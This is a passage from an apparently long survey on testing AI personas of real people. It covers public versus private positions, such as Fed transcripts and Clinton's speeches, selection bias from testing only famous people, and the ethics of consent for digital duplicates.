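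Tarullo also shows why abstentions are hard to interpret. He told colleagues in 2016 that he had abstained for several years on one of the committee's statements, instead of dissenting, because he thought it was important for the committee to seem able to agree. A model that treats abstention as indifference would badly misrepresent his views.

### Candidates' survey answers and their votes

Legislators rarely leave transcripts of their private arguments, so political scientists have looked for other evidence of what legislators want. Project Vote Smart, a non-partisan group, used to send US congressional candidates a long questionnaire on policy. In *The Effects of Party and Preferences on Congressional Roll-Call Voting* (2001), Stephen Ansolabehere, James Snyder and Charles Stewart compared the winners' answers with their later votes.

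They wanted to know whether parties change how members vote or merely bring together people who already agree. If Republicans vote alike only because they hold similar views, a member's party should add nothing once the researcher knows the member's views. In simplified form, the test for each vote is

vote = a + b × survey position + c × party

The researcher estimates a, b and c from everyone's votes. If two members gave identical answers to the survey but belong to different parties, the first two terms are the same for both, so any difference in their predicted votes comes from c. If c is zero, party made no difference on that vote.

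Ansolabehere and colleagues found that members' own positions strongly influenced their votes, but that party often did too, especially on close votes. Party leaders have little reason to pressure members when they are going to win or lose by a hundred votes. For a persona test, close votes are therefore the least reliable guide to a member's own opinion, although researchers and journalists often consider them the most important.

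Their estimates of party influence will be too high if the survey measures members' views only roughly, because the estimates will include the effects of views the survey missed. Project Vote Smart also published the answers for voters, so candidates had good reason to give popular answers or, if they had none, to leave the questionnaire blank. In a companion study, the same researchers found that candidates' answers followed their national party much more closely than opinion in their district. Candidates may have sincerely agreed with their parties, or they may already have been repeating party positions during the campaign.

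The Swiss questionnaire that Berdoz and colleagues used has the same weakness, because candidates fill it in to get elected. It does cover questions that never reach a vote, and candidates answer it before party leaders have a bill to pass. Comparing the answers with later votes shows how far members depart from what they promised, which may not be what they privately think.

### Hillary Clinton's "private position"

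In April 2013, between leaving the State Department and running for president, Hillary Clinton gave a paid speech to a trade group for apartment owners. She said people get nervous if they can watch all the back-room deals in politics, so "you need both a public and a private position". WikiLeaks published the remark in October 2016 from emails stolen from her campaign chairman. Her opponents took it as an admission of dishonesty. Clinton answered in a debate that she had been describing how Abraham Lincoln used different arguments with different people to win votes in Congress for the amendment that abolished slavery.

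Clinton's remark was about a method of negotiation. It does not prove that politicians believe one thing and say another, though it is often cited as proof. She did not name any issue on which her public and private positions differed, so nobody could make a test item out of the remark.

Another leaked passage is more useful. In May 2013 Clinton told a Brazilian bank's audience that she dreamed of a common market across the Americas with open trade and open borders. As a candidate in 2015 she opposed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a large trade agreement that she had praised as secretary of state. A persona trained on the speech would probably favour the agreement, and one trained on the campaign would oppose it. The speech wasn't meant for voters, but the bank had paid Clinton to give it and bankers tend to like free trade, so it may not have been candid.

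### The public position as the target

Researchers disagree about which of these answers a persona should have to match. The simplest view is that a persona of anyone in office should match that person's public positions. Voters choose a senator based on those positions and can remove the senator for abandoning them. A citizen who asks a persona where Theresa May stood on Brexit in 2018 needs to know what her government was trying to do. Obama's reply to Axelrod supports this view, because he treats a position as something a politician adopts after considering the law, the coalition and the voters, not as an inaccurate report of personal feelings.

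A test set for this target can consist entirely of votes and public statements, and should exclude leaked and formerly secret records. Each item needs a date and the person's office at the time, and the researcher should remove tactical votes like Reid's. The vote is also the right answer for forecasting whether a bill will pass.

The target also suits delegates that must meet Jarrett and colleagues' standard, which is that the group should reach the same outcome as it would with the real person present. By that standard, Tarullo's stand-in should have voted for the rise, because Tarullo did.

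But a persona that reproduces a person's public positions can make choices that person wouldn't want. Suppose Wong had asked an AI assistant in mid-2010 to pick which motions she would want to support at a closed party meeting. An assistant trained on her television interviews would have rejected the motion to allow same-sex marriage.

### Private values as the target

People who want AI systems to serve individuals therefore have a reason to aim to represent people's private values. A personal assistant doesn't need to please voters, and if it acts on what its user says under pressure, that pressure will also affect decisions the user could have made free of it.

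A test set for this target needs confidential answers from the person, or records that the person did not expect the public to see. Few of either exist for public figures, and the Fed's are at least five years old by the time anyone can read them. Without such records, researchers can't check a model's inference from the person's public view to their private one. Whether researchers should make that inference at all is a separate question.

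A person's private values are also less clear than they seem. Tarullo preferred to leave rates alone, and he also valued a united committee. His vote went against his preference on rates but expressed his wish for unity. Calling it insincere would ignore that he cared enough about unity to act on it. A good test would include separate questions about which rate he preferred and whether he would dissent to get it, because the question of his "real view" has no single answer.

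A more basic objection, supported by good evidence, is that private records are also performances, for a smaller audience. Fed officials spoke differently once they knew that the public would eventually read their words. Peskoff and colleagues believe that members sometimes voice dissent in meetings to set up later discussions. Clinton was also speaking to paying audiences.

The objection shows that no record gives direct access to a person's values, but some records are better evidence than others. A statement is weaker evidence when the speaker would have had a reason to make it even if it were false. Fed governors, for example, have a reason to appear united in public whatever they think. Tarullo may have explained his reluctance to colleagues in order to slow the next rise, but he would have had that motive only if he really did want rates to stay low. The transcripts from before 1993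 are better still in one respect, because the speakers were trying to persuade each other and not future readers.

Researchers could also check whether a privately stated view predicts what someone does once the pressure has gone. Tarullo left the Fed in 2017 and argued publicly that autumn that central bankers had no reliable theory of inflation, which fits the doubts he had expressed privately. Wong campaigned for same-sex marriage once her party allowed it. Such examples are easy to pick out in hindsight, so a proper study would take every private disagreement in a set of transcripts, use it to predict the speaker's later statements, and test whether those predictions beat ones based on the official votes. If they did not, sceptics would have a strong case for treating the transcripts as another performance.

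### Separate tests for each

The remaining option is to test public statements, votes and private views separately. The researcher tells the persona which setting it is in and scores it against the record from that setting. A persona of Tarullo would have to argue on television against a rate rise, explain to colleagues why it was going along with one, and then vote for it. To get all three right, it would need some grasp of both the rate he preferred and how strongly he had to disagree before he would dissent, and no single record shows both.

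This design is the most informative, and it doesn't require the researcher to decide which record shows Tarullo's real views. It works only if the researcher reports the cases where the records disagree. On Meade's figures, a persona that copied members' official votes could match their stated preferences on the rate up to 96% of the time and still miss all of the 31 or more occasions when a member argued one way and voted the other. An average over all the votes would hide these misses, which the test is meant to find.

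Those 31 occasions span nine years and 12 voting seats, an average of between two and three per seat. That is enough to compare two methods of building personas, but not to certify a persona of any one member. For most public figures, the researcher will have no private record, so they can run only the public half of the test. The score then measures how well the persona matches the person's public positions, and the researcher should describe it that way.

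## Whether results on prominent people hold for everyone else

Researchers can compare Tarullo's votes with his private remarks only because he held high office. Most people have never cast a recorded vote or given an interview, yet they are the most likely users of an AI delegate or assistant. Selection bias occurs when the people tested differ from the people the result is supposed to describe, in ways that affect the score. Public figures differ most obviously in prominence, meaning how widely known and heavily documented they are.

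### An invented population

Suppose a persona is right 85% of the time for famous people, 70% for people with a moderate public record, such as local officials, and 60% for everyone else. Suppose also that these groups make up 0.1%, 5% and 94.9% of the population. Average accuracy across the population is then

0.001 × 85% + 0.05 × 70% + 0.949 × 60% = 60.5%

A researcher who tests only famous people will report 85% accuracy, which is 24.5 points above the population average of 60.5%. Testing more famous people would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce this gap. Famous people are such a small share of the population that even perfect accuracy on them would raise the average by less than 0.02 points.

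The 85% figure is still the right one for someone who wants to simulate famous people. It is misleading only when someone applies it to other people, such as when a company cites results on senators to sell AI delegates to the general public.

### How fame gets people into a test

People often have to be famous to be included in these studies. For WikiPersonas, Tang and colleagues needed people who were already well known to the public and well represented in GPT-4's knowledge. Li and colleagues needed people with many interviews in English, and most of those they found appear in Western media.

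Raters can narrow the sample further by skipping people they don't know. *Language Models Can Be Used to Approximate the Perceived Personality*, a Stanford student project by Cao, started with the 300 people whose Wikipedia pages had the most views. Each of 600 participants was asked to rate the personalities of ten of them and could skip anyone unfamiliar. Cao kept the 218 people with more than ten ratings, which removed more than a quarter of the list. Each person came up about 20 times on average, so most of those removed had been skipped by around half or more of the participants asked about them.

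Prominent people differ from others in how much of models' training data is about them, how long their records are, what kind of people they are and what others ask them. Any of these differences can raise or lower a model's score.

### What models have read about them

Models tend to recall more about subjects that people read and write about often. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested models' recall of facts about many kinds of subject. For 78 of them, recognition had a correlation of 0.774 with Wikipedia page views and 0.502 with the number of languages in which Wikipedia covers the subject.

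Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, measured recognition more directly. They gave 36 models the names and roles of people, software tools and other subjects, and asked what the models knew about each. A model got credit only for a specific, correct fact that it could not have guessed from the role. Scores for invented people were 2% or less.

| Group | Average share of models that recognised each person |
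|---|---|
| Winners of the Nobel Prize, Turing Award or Fields Medal | above 95% |
| Computer science faculty | 55% |
| Working researchers | 40% |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 12% |

Even the medallists are probably better documented than most people. Recognition also varies between people with similar jobs. Among computer science faculty, recognition averaged 64% in the United States, 33% in China and 26% in India, and it was 8.5 points higher for people with typically male names than for people with typically female names. Faculty at MIT and Berkeley were better recognised than similarly cited faculty at San Diego and Irvine. Li and Shi attribute the differences between institutions and countries to how much English text about researchers is online. A test that selects people whom models recognise will therefore favour some countries and institutions,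 even among equally accomplished people.

Recognizing a person can raise a model's score by helping it recall the right answer, but it can also mislead the model. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted a small Llama 3 model's answers into correct answers, mistakes based on associations the model had learned about the subject, and other mistakes. Correct answers rose from 5% for the least viewed subjects to 52% for the most viewed, but mistakes based on associations also rose, from 1% to 14%. Their share of all mistakes rose from about 1% to 29%. A persona could go wrong in the same way. If a model strongly associates an actor with environmental campaigning, it may have the persona support an environmental law that the actor opposes. For someone it doesn't recognize, it might give the most common answer and be right more often.

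Even when a person is famous, a model may not know all of their opinions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that as subjects became more prominent, models' recognition of their names rose much faster than recall of their founding dates. Apparently, a model can recall a fact only if that fact itself appears often in the training data. A model may therefore recall a senator's biography in detail but know nothing about the senator's view of a minor bill.

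Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested when a model's recall of a person affects its answer. They took 995 of the people with the most viewed Wikipedia pages. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna each recognised between 93% and 99% of them. Wang and Song put each name into a short text about an ordinary person and asked the models to label that person's occupation, age and country using only the text. They repeated this with less familiar names in the same text, so any difference in the labels had to come from the name.

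When the text contradicted the celebrity's real details, no model gave the remembered answer. But when the text left out the occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's real occupation 17 points more often than when the text used an invented name. This happened only with people Luna recognised, and the other two models showed no such effect. If personas behave similarly, fame should help most on questions that the grounding material does not cover.

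Fame may also affect the judge. In the same study, a famous name on a job application with few qualifications raised two models' ratings of the applicant's leadership by 0.22 and 0.28 points out of 10. InterviewSim gives its judges the person's name when they rate how well the persona's answer matches the real one. Comparing two answers is a different task from rating an applicant, but it would be easy to test whether the name affects these ratings too by hiding it from the judges.

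### How much of their record survives

A long record gives a persona more material and makes it more likely that the person has already answered a similar question. The people in InterviewSim have between 28 and 4,259 recorded answers each. An ordinary person would need many hours of interviews to match the group's average.

Long records also contain more opinions that the person has since abandoned, and they can take up too much of a prompt. In Li, Gong and Jiang's simulation of the US House, accuracy fell as the list of past votes grew. A long record can also make a test stricter, because the judge has more facts that the persona might contradict.

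Some public figures have long records that are mostly old. Tang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to write questions on dated topics for people who had become less public, such as Bill Clinton. A model could recall Clinton's opinions from the 1990s accurately and still misrepresent his current views, whereas a short interview with an ordinary person at least records what that person thinks now.

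### What kind of people they are

Famous people are not a representative sample of the population. Of Wang and Song's 995 people, 382 worked in film and television and 229 in sport, compared with 123 in politics.

WikiPersonas shows how letting a model choose the people can add to this skew. GPT-4 chose Bernie Sanders to represent liberals, Donald Trump conservatives, Rand Paul libertarians and Joe Biden centrists, while Barack Obama represents men, adults and married people with children. The median age of the 50 people is 57, and Tang and colleagues classify all of them as wealthy or moderately wealthy. In all 11 topic groups, most people live in the United States. Most are white in eight groups and male in seven. The diet group consists entirely of women living in California. Tang and colleagues say they did not intend this and suggest that GPT-4 may have learned it from articles about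 Hollywood diets.

They compared accuracy across demographic groups and saw no bias. This is mildly reassuring, but with 50 people the groups were very small, and the sample included no poor people, so it cannot show how well the method works for them.

Public figures who stand for a position are probably easier to simulate than the people they represent. Knowing that someone follows a ketogenic diet answers many questions about recipes, far more than knowing that they finished high school answers about any topic. When Tang and colleagues tested their shared model on a topic it had not been trained on, it scored 71% on the diet group's divergent questions and 58% on the education group's. The difference could be chance, since each group had only about five people, but it is in the expected direction.

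Politicians' views on different issues are also more closely related than other people's. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared candidates for Congress with the American public. A candidate's position on one issue predicted their positions on others much better than an ordinary voter's did. A method that predicts unseen answers from known ones, as Berdoz and colleagues did with Swiss candidates, could therefore do worse on Swiss voters, even with each voter's answers to the same 48 questions.

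A person's strong or unusual opinions can also lower a model's score. A model that defaults to the most common answer will often be right about someone with ordinary views and wrong about a celebrity known for rejecting those views. This may partly explain why models do poorly on some parties at the political extremes.

### What people ask them

Interviewers ask famous people about what made them famous. These people often have rehearsed answers, which a model may have read many times. An ordinary person's assistant faces questions that no journalist has ever asked that person, such as whether to accept a job in another city.

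Tang and colleagues checked whether public information could settle their questions, rating each from 1 (definitely) to 3 (probably not). The table shows seven of the ten people they checked, with five questions of each kind per person.

| Person | Personal questions | Divergent questions |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Halle Berry | 1.0 | 1.2 |
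| Beyoncé | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Yoshua Bengio | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Bill Clinton | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Barack Obama | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Average of all ten | 1.18 | 1.44 |

For Bengio, an AI researcher, the public record could settle his group's questions about AI but was less helpful on his personal ones. For Beyoncé, whom GPT-4 chose to represent the southern United States, the reverse was true. So even very famous people have well-documented views only on some subjects. Tang and colleagues also wanted to avoid pairs of answers that differed on matters the public record leaves open, such as Serena Williams's political affiliation. Avoiding such pairs makes the labels easier to check, but it removes the kind of question an ordinary user's assistant would usually face.

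Questions to famous people are not always easier for a persona to answer, because some ask for exact biographical details that it can easily get wrong. In InterviewSim, contradictions were generally most common for people in film, television and music and, depending on the method, least common for scientists and academics or for people in public service. A test with fewer actors might therefore produce fewer contradictions even if the personas were no better.

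### How the best method can change

Selection bias can raise some methods' scores more than others, and so change which method ranks first. Prompting with a name, unlike other methods, depends on the model recognising the person.

Suppose a persona prompted with only a name is right 85% of the time when the model knows the person's views. Otherwise it gives the most common answer and is right 60% of the time. If k is the share of people whose views the model knows, then

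accuracy with a name = 85% × k + 60% × (1 − k)

Suppose a second persona is given 20 of the person's earlier answers but no name, and is right 75% of the time for everybody. Giving the name is more accurate only if k is above (75 − 60) / (85 − 60), or 0.6. The table combines these invented accuracies with Li and Shi's recognition rates.

| Group | k | Name only | Earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
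| Prize winners | 0.95 | 84% | 75% |
| Computer science faculty | 0.55 | 74% | 75% |
| Working researchers | 0.40 | 70% | 75% |
| Olympiad gold medallists | 0.12 | 63% | 75% |
| People unknown to the model | 0 | 60% | 75% |

A researcher who tested only prize winners would recommend using the name, which is the worse choice for every other group. The real k is probably lower for all the groups, because Li and Shi counted a model as recognising someone if it could state one specific fact about them, even if that fact wasn't one of the person's opinions.

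WikiPersonas supports the same conclusion. On divergent questions, the shared model did better with a person's name than with their earlier answers. But if the model had never encountered the person, the name would carry little more information than a meaningless tag, except perhaps a hint of gender or ethnicity. Such a tag hardly helped the model, so the earlier answers would then work better than the name. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their best reference methods, the name and the description GPT-4 wrote from it, do not extend to people who are not famous.

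### From 100 people to 1,000

InterviewSim allows a more direct check. Li and colleagues ran their main comparison on 100 people with an average of 1,375 earlier answers each, then tested three of the methods again on all 1,000 people. The other 900 people had an average of 437 answers each. The table gives content similarity and the contradiction ratio.

| Material in the prompt | Similarity, best-documented 100 | Similarity, all 1,000 | Contradictions, best-documented 100 | Contradictions, all 1,000 |
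|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 3.27 | 3.27 | 7.1% | 9.0% |
| Wikipedia profile | 3.31 | 3.27 | 6.3% | 8.5% |
| 100 answers in date order | 3.24 | 3.43 | 6.1% | 8.5% |

Contradictions rose by 27% for the name alone, 35% for the Wikipedia profile and 40% for the earlier answers. The actual difference between the two groups is larger, because the 1,000 include the 100. If each person counts equally, the ratios for the other 900 are about 9.2%, 8.7% and 8.8%.

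Li and colleagues conclude that factual consistency is especially sensitive to how much interview material a person has. But the persona given only a name also contradicted the record more often, and it had no interview material in either test. The persona given 100 answers had the full 100 in both tests for all but the people with the shortest records. Something other than the amount of interview material must therefore explain much of the rise in contradictions. The model's training data may contain less about the other 900 people, or they may differ in profession or in the questions they were asked.

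With every method, average quiz accuracy and personality similarity were slightly higher across all 1,000 people than among the 100 best-documented, so the remaining results do not show a general decline. On content similarity, earlier answers ranked last of the three methods among the best-documented people but first in the full set. One possible reason is that 100 answers are about 7% of the earlier record for that group and 23% for the rest, so they give a fuller picture of somebody with a short record. Testing only the 100 best-documented people would have underrated the method that worked best overall.

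Li and colleagues also divided the 100 people into three tiers by the size of their records. Compared with using the name alone, adding relevant earlier answers raised similarity, as judged by GPT-4o, by 0.26 in the lowest tier, 0.21 in the middle and 0.24 in the highest. The gains were similar across tiers, but everyone in the comparison had more than 1,000 earlier answers, so the results provide little evidence about how much prominence matters for people with as few as ten.

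The personas of Federal Reserve officials are a better counterexample. Schmid had the smallest record, yet his persona was the easiest to identify. Across the 17 officials, Helm and Dassori found that those with larger records tended to have less identifiable personas (Kendall's τ = −0.37). This was true in roughly two-thirds of pairs. An advantage of this comparison is that the officials all did similar work. However, a distinctive persona may not be accurate, and even the least documented official is far more prominent than most people.

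### Famous and ordinary people in the same test

Nobody seems to have given the same opinion test to personas of both famous and ordinary people. The closest work is *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026), which audits the personal data that eight models associate with the names of well-known people and everyday residents of the European Union. It therefore bears more on whether a model recognizes someone than on whether it can represent their views.

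Comparing scores from separate studies does not isolate the effect of fame. Park and colleagues' personas of ordinary Americans scored lower on survey questions than GPT-4.1 did on InterviewSim's quiz when given only a person's name, but the two studies also differed in their questions, models and scoring.

Failures on obscure people may also be hard to notice, because a model may sound as confident representing them as it does representing a prominent person. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on rarely mentioned facts, reports that models make more mistakes about less popular subjects, but their confidence does not fall to match.

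*LLMpedia* (2026) had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia, moving step by step from one subject to others further away. Among subjects that Wikipedia also covers, the share of claims the researchers could confirm fell from 94% one step from the start to 56% six steps away. The share they couldn't check against the sources rose from 4% to 43%, while false claims stayed below 2% throughout. An encyclopedia writer can leave out what it doesn't know, but a persona usually has to answer the question it is asked. The study still shows why researchers with only public sources may be unable to test personas of obscure people. For example, a persona could correctly give a shop assistant's view on the minimum wage, and they would have no way to confirm it.

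### Local politicians and other modest records

One remedy is to test less famous people whose views are on record. The New Hampshire House of Representatives has 400 members, about one for every 3,500 residents, and publishes its roll-call votes. Its members' votes are as easy to score as those of US senators, but a model has probably read much less about most of them. Backbenchers in national parliaments offer a similar comparison, with the advantage that they vote on the same bills as their leaders.

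Some studies have already tested less prominent people. Kreutner and colleagues simulated almost all members of the European Parliament, most of whom are not famous. Merrill and Srivastava simulated school board members and local councillors. Such tests reduce the effect of recall. But local politicians still have stronger and more orderly opinions than most voters, and a backbencher under party discipline may be easier to predict than a famous rebel.

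*Wiki-Talkie* (2026) builds personas of Wikipedia's volunteer editors, a less political group, from the pages where they describe themselves. One of its researchers checked 50 of the profiles, ten in each of five languages, and found that the source page supported the relevant information in every one. Editors are closer to ordinary people than film stars are, but they have chosen to write about themselves in public and to spend their free time on an encyclopedia.

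### Sampling by prominence

A researcher can also choose equal numbers of people at several levels of prominence and report the results for each level separately. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), a study of factual errors, does this with subjects from Chinese Wikipedia. It groups them by monthly page views (fewer than 1,000, 1,000 to 100,000, and more than 100,000) and samples 30 from each group.

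Sampling each group equally shows where accuracy falls, but the plain average of the groups' results is not the accuracy for the whole population. In the invented population, that average would be (85 + 70 + 60) / 3, or 71.7%. The researcher has to weight each group by its real size to get the correct figure of 60.5%. Page views are also not useful for people without a Wikipedia page, which is nearly everyone.

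Testing recognition directly avoids that problem, but the researcher should ask the model for facts about the person, not just whether it knows them. Li and Shi asked models which of two names they recognised better. The answers tracked how widely known each name was across all the models, and had almost no relation to what the model giving the answer could recall.

### Reweighting and hidden names

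Reweighting corrects for a sample with the wrong mix of people. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose a test has 80 men and 20 women, and the persona is right 80% of the time for the men and 70% for the women. The plain average is 78%. In a population that is half female, each man gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each woman 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and the weighted average is 75%.

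The correction makes the result less precise, because it relies heavily on 20 women. The effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 100² / 156.25 = 64

so the 100 people give about as much precision as 64 would with equal weights. More seriously, no weight can stand in for a missing group. WikiPersonas has no poor people to weight upwards. Nor does giving famous women more weight make them resemble women whom nobody has written about.

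Hiding names instead reduces the model's reliance on recall but does not eliminate it, and it does not address differences in records, people and questions. Wang and Song's design, which keeps the material identical and changes only the name, could show how much of a persona's answer comes from recognition.

### Pairing famous people with ordinary ones

The best way to test whether results on public figures hold for everyone else is to recruit ordinary people who match them in age, nationality and education, then ask both groups the same questions. This is also the most expensive way, and public figures might decline to take part. A cheaper option is to ask ordinary people questions that public figures have already answered, such as those in the Swiss candidates' questionnaire.

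Such a study could divide up the 25-point gap between famous and ordinary people in the invented population. Suppose accuracy for the famous starts at 85% and changes as follows:

- Hiding their names lowers it to 74%, so recognition of the name accounts for 11 points.
- Cutting their records to the length of the ordinary people's lowers it to 70%, so longer records account for 4.
- Asking them the questions that the ordinary people answered lowers it to 66%, so easier questions account for another 4.
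- Ordinary people score 60% under the same conditions. The last 6 points reflect differences between the people, along with any recall that hiding names failed to prevent.

The order of the steps can change the figures. Adding a name may raise a persona's score by only a few points if it already has 1,000 earlier answers, but by many more if it has ten, so the researcher should try more than one order. The exercise is still worthwhile because the sources of the gap call for different solutions. A developer can make up for a short record by interviewing the user, but can't change how well known the user is.

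### What a test on the famous can still establish

Researchers who test only famous people have two reasonable defences. The first is that a test can rank methods correctly even if its scores are too high. Tang and colleagues expect their main findings to hold for other people because the descriptions inferred from earlier answers never used a name, although they concede that the questions and preferences may be peculiar to famous people. This defence is strongest when the test compares two ways of summarising the same earlier answers with the names hidden, since fame helps neither much. It fails when one method uses the name, or when one of two models was trained on more text about the people in the test. The change of order in InterviewSim shows that it can also fail for less obvious reasons.

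The other defence is that a score on famous people sets an upper limit, because a persona that cannot represent a senator with decades of speeches will not represent the senator's neighbour either. This is plausible for a persona that relies on public sources, since there are hardly any about the neighbour. It does not hold for a persona that can interview the neighbour, who may speak more frankly in two hours than the senator has in 20 years, and about the subjects the persona will have to deal with. Nor does it hold if famous people are harder to simulate for some other reason. In InterviewSim, the persona with 100 earlier answers scored 3.24 on content similarity for the best-documented people and 3.43 for all 1,000, so the supposed limit was too low even for other public figures.

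## Whether testing on real people needs their consent

Researchers need a person's cooperation to build a persona from an interview, but they can build one from the public record without telling the person. Kreutner and colleagues, for example, simulated 710 members of the European Parliament using public votes, debates and biographical facts.

Whether researchers should ask permission anyway depends on what they do with the persona. The table lists four acts separately, though a single project may combine them.

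| Act | Example | What the person might object to |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a recorded vote | Forecasting that a senator will oppose a bill | Very little, if readers know it is a forecast |
| Generating first-person text | "I oppose this bill because my father was a farmer" | Words and reasons the person never gave |
| Releasing a named dataset or model | Publishing a persona for others to download | Strangers using it for purposes the researchers never intended |
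| Putting a persona into use | Offering fans a chatbot of an actor | People believing it, or a company profiting from it |

Kreutner and colleagues predicted votes, had the model explain those votes in the members' voices, and released the personas. They do not propose using language models to make actual political decisions.

Tech Policy Press' *Deepfakes and Beyond* sorts AI imitations of people by whether the person is alive and whether they consented. Both questions matter, but this scheme puts a researcher's unpublished test of an actor's views in the same category as a company's unauthorised chatbot of that actor.

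### The case for going ahead without asking

Parliaments publish votes by name so that the public can examine them. A senator who votes on a tax bill is using power over other people, and they have a good claim to study how the senator uses it. Political scientists were modelling such votes in the early 1980s, and Kreutner and colleagues cite attempts from as early as 2011 to predict them from the text of bills. A language model's forecast is the same kind of statement as those earlier forecasts. It can also help voters hold a representative to account by letting them object to a likely vote before it happens.

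Requiring consent would also bias the results. Suppose a persona predicts 95% of votes correctly for 80 loyal senators and 70% for 20 who often rebel, an average of 90%. If 15 of the rebels refuse to take part, the average for the remaining 85 senators rises to 93.5%, even though the persona's predictions are no better for any of them.

Testing can protect the people a model simulates. People already ask chatbots what politicians think, and the chatbots answer whether or not anyone has tested their accuracy. If a model often gets a senator's position wrong, the senator benefits from somebody finding out.

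Biographers and satirists don't need permission either. A biographer may spend years working out a politician's motives against the politician's wishes, and satirists write invented dialogue for politicians.

These arguments fully justify predicting votes but are weaker for first-person text. "The senator will probably vote no" is clearly the forecaster's claim, and it can be checked against the vote. A paragraph in the senator's voice reads like the senator's own statement, and votes don't reveal whether the senator holds the reasons it gives. Readers of satire know that the words are invented, but someone who finds a persona's answer copied onto social media may not.

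### The case for asking first

One objection is that gathering public remarks changes what they reveal. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the idea behind this objection in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). On her account, people share information in a particular setting, and the norms of that setting determine who may learn it and what they may do with it. Moving the information to another setting can violate those norms even if the information was never secret.

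Suppose a musician mentions insomnia on a podcast, a childhood church in a magazine and a quarrel with a brother on local radio. Each audience hears only one of these remarks, but an AI persona built from all three can answer questions about the musician's health, faith and family that no interviewer asked. Li and colleagues, who gathered an average of 23.5 interviews per person for InterviewSim, accept that this creates privacy and reputational risks "beyond ordinary viewing".

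Nissenbaum's argument hardly applies to roll-call votes. Newspapers and campaign groups have long compiled these into scorecards, so legislators should expect people to collect and compare their votes. A guest on a cookery programme has much less reason to expect a model to analyse the conversation for political views.

A persona can also attribute to people views they do not hold. Even InterviewSim's hybrid method produced roughly 1,800 to 4,300 answers, depending on the judge, that contradicted what the 100 people in the main test had said. Li and colleagues kept the personas private, so these errors did little harm. A public chatbot with the same error rate would spread false statements about the people it imitated.

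False reasons may be harder to spot than false positions. Kreutner and colleagues warn that their personas defended positions the politicians had voted against, using plausible explanations that contained true details from the politicians' lives. A reader could discover that the simulated Sinn Féin member was wrong to support the nature law by looking up the real member's vote. But if the persona had predicted the vote correctly and invented the motive, the reader would have nothing to check the motive against.

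The people simulated in these tests also bear risks without any direct benefit. Li and colleagues acknowledge this about their own subjects, who may suffer the consequences of an inaccurate simulation. Their paper lists impersonation, reputational harm, unauthorised commercial use, surveillance and targeted persuasion as risks, and cites Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data collected for another purpose. Bukingolts, in *Mimetic AI Systems*, adds fraud and the loss of trust in online information. Volunteers in medical research also accept risks for other people's benefit, but researchers ask for their consent first.

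Consent matters more when the risk is larger. A private test that reports only averages carries little risk, and asking 1,000 celebrities for consent would probably end the project. The risk is much larger when researchers release a downloadable persona of a named actor, which they no longer control.

### Digital duplicates

Philosophers call an AI recreation of a real person a digital duplicate. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed a test for when making and using one is acceptable, which *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* describes as suitable for any field. A duplicate passes if:

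- the person has given informed consent to its creation and continuing use;
- it has at least some positive value;
- people who deal with it know that it is a duplicate;
- somebody has taken appropriate steps to reduce the risks;
- the situation does not call for the real person, as an evening conversation with a spouse does.

Under their standard of consent, the person must know who is making the duplicate and why, should be able to try it before anyone else does, and may withdraw at any time.

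Danaher and Nyholm claim only that meeting all five conditions is enough to make a duplicate permissible. One that fails a condition might still be permissible for another reason, such as the public interest in studying a politician. So the Dennett model is permissible under the test, but the test does not settle whether InterviewSim was acceptable.

Danaher and Nyholm also consider an objection to requiring consent: people may throw darts at a picture of their boss without asking, so they should also be allowed to make a private chatbot of the boss for the same purpose. They reply that the chatbot may not stay private, and that making it requires far more personal data than a picture does. A researcher can address the first concern by using a secure computer, but would still need the personal data.

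They expect reducing the risks to be the hardest of their five conditions to meet, because digital files are easy to copy and hard to destroy. A researcher may promise to delete a persona if the person it represents objects, but can keep that promise only while nobody else has a copy.

Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026) later proposed treating consent as one consideration among several, in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*. They start from harm and proportionality, then consider whether there is permission to use the information, whether the duplicate is transparent and authentic, and who has access to it. How much each counts depends on the setting, such as medicine, education or entertainment. Nyholm is one of the 23 authors, as is Eric Schwitzgebel, who led the work on the Dennett model.

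This approach suits research on public figures better than a fixed consent rule, because it can treat a vote forecast and a celebrity chatbot differently. Its weakness is that it depends on someone's judgment, and researchers who want to publish a dataset have an interest in finding its risks proportionate.

### When the person has died

*Results* (2022), a post on Schwitzgebel's blog The Splintered Mind, reports that the team built its model with Dennett's "permission and cooperation". In 2023 Dennett called for a ban on "counterfeit people", meaning AI systems that pass for human. His agreement to the experiment is consistent with that, because its readers knew that a machine had written four of the five answers to each question. Dennett died in April 2024. If consent must be ongoing, nobody can now consent to a new use of the model or withdraw consent on his behalf, unless he left instructions.

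Danaher and Nyholm think people keep some interest after death in how others use their identity, but that this interest fades. They compare it with copyright, which often lasts about 70 years after death, and suggest a similar period in which others should not make duplicates of a person without prior consent. They allow that research on a well-known politician might justify an exception.

The comparison with copyright supports a time limit but not any particular number of years, because copyright protects works that heirs can sell, whereas a false persona can damage a reputation or distort history. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* considers digital duplicates of Holocaust survivors, where the main concern is distorting history. If a duplicate invents a memory, it adds false testimony to a record that others are already trying to discredit, and the survivor is no longer alive to correct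 it.

Dead people are convenient test subjects because their views no longer change, but researchers can't ask them whether an answer was right. A persona of a dead politician can still be scored against the politician's votes and letters, though nobody can confirm its answers about events after the politician's death.

### Do celebrities have a stronger claim than politicians?

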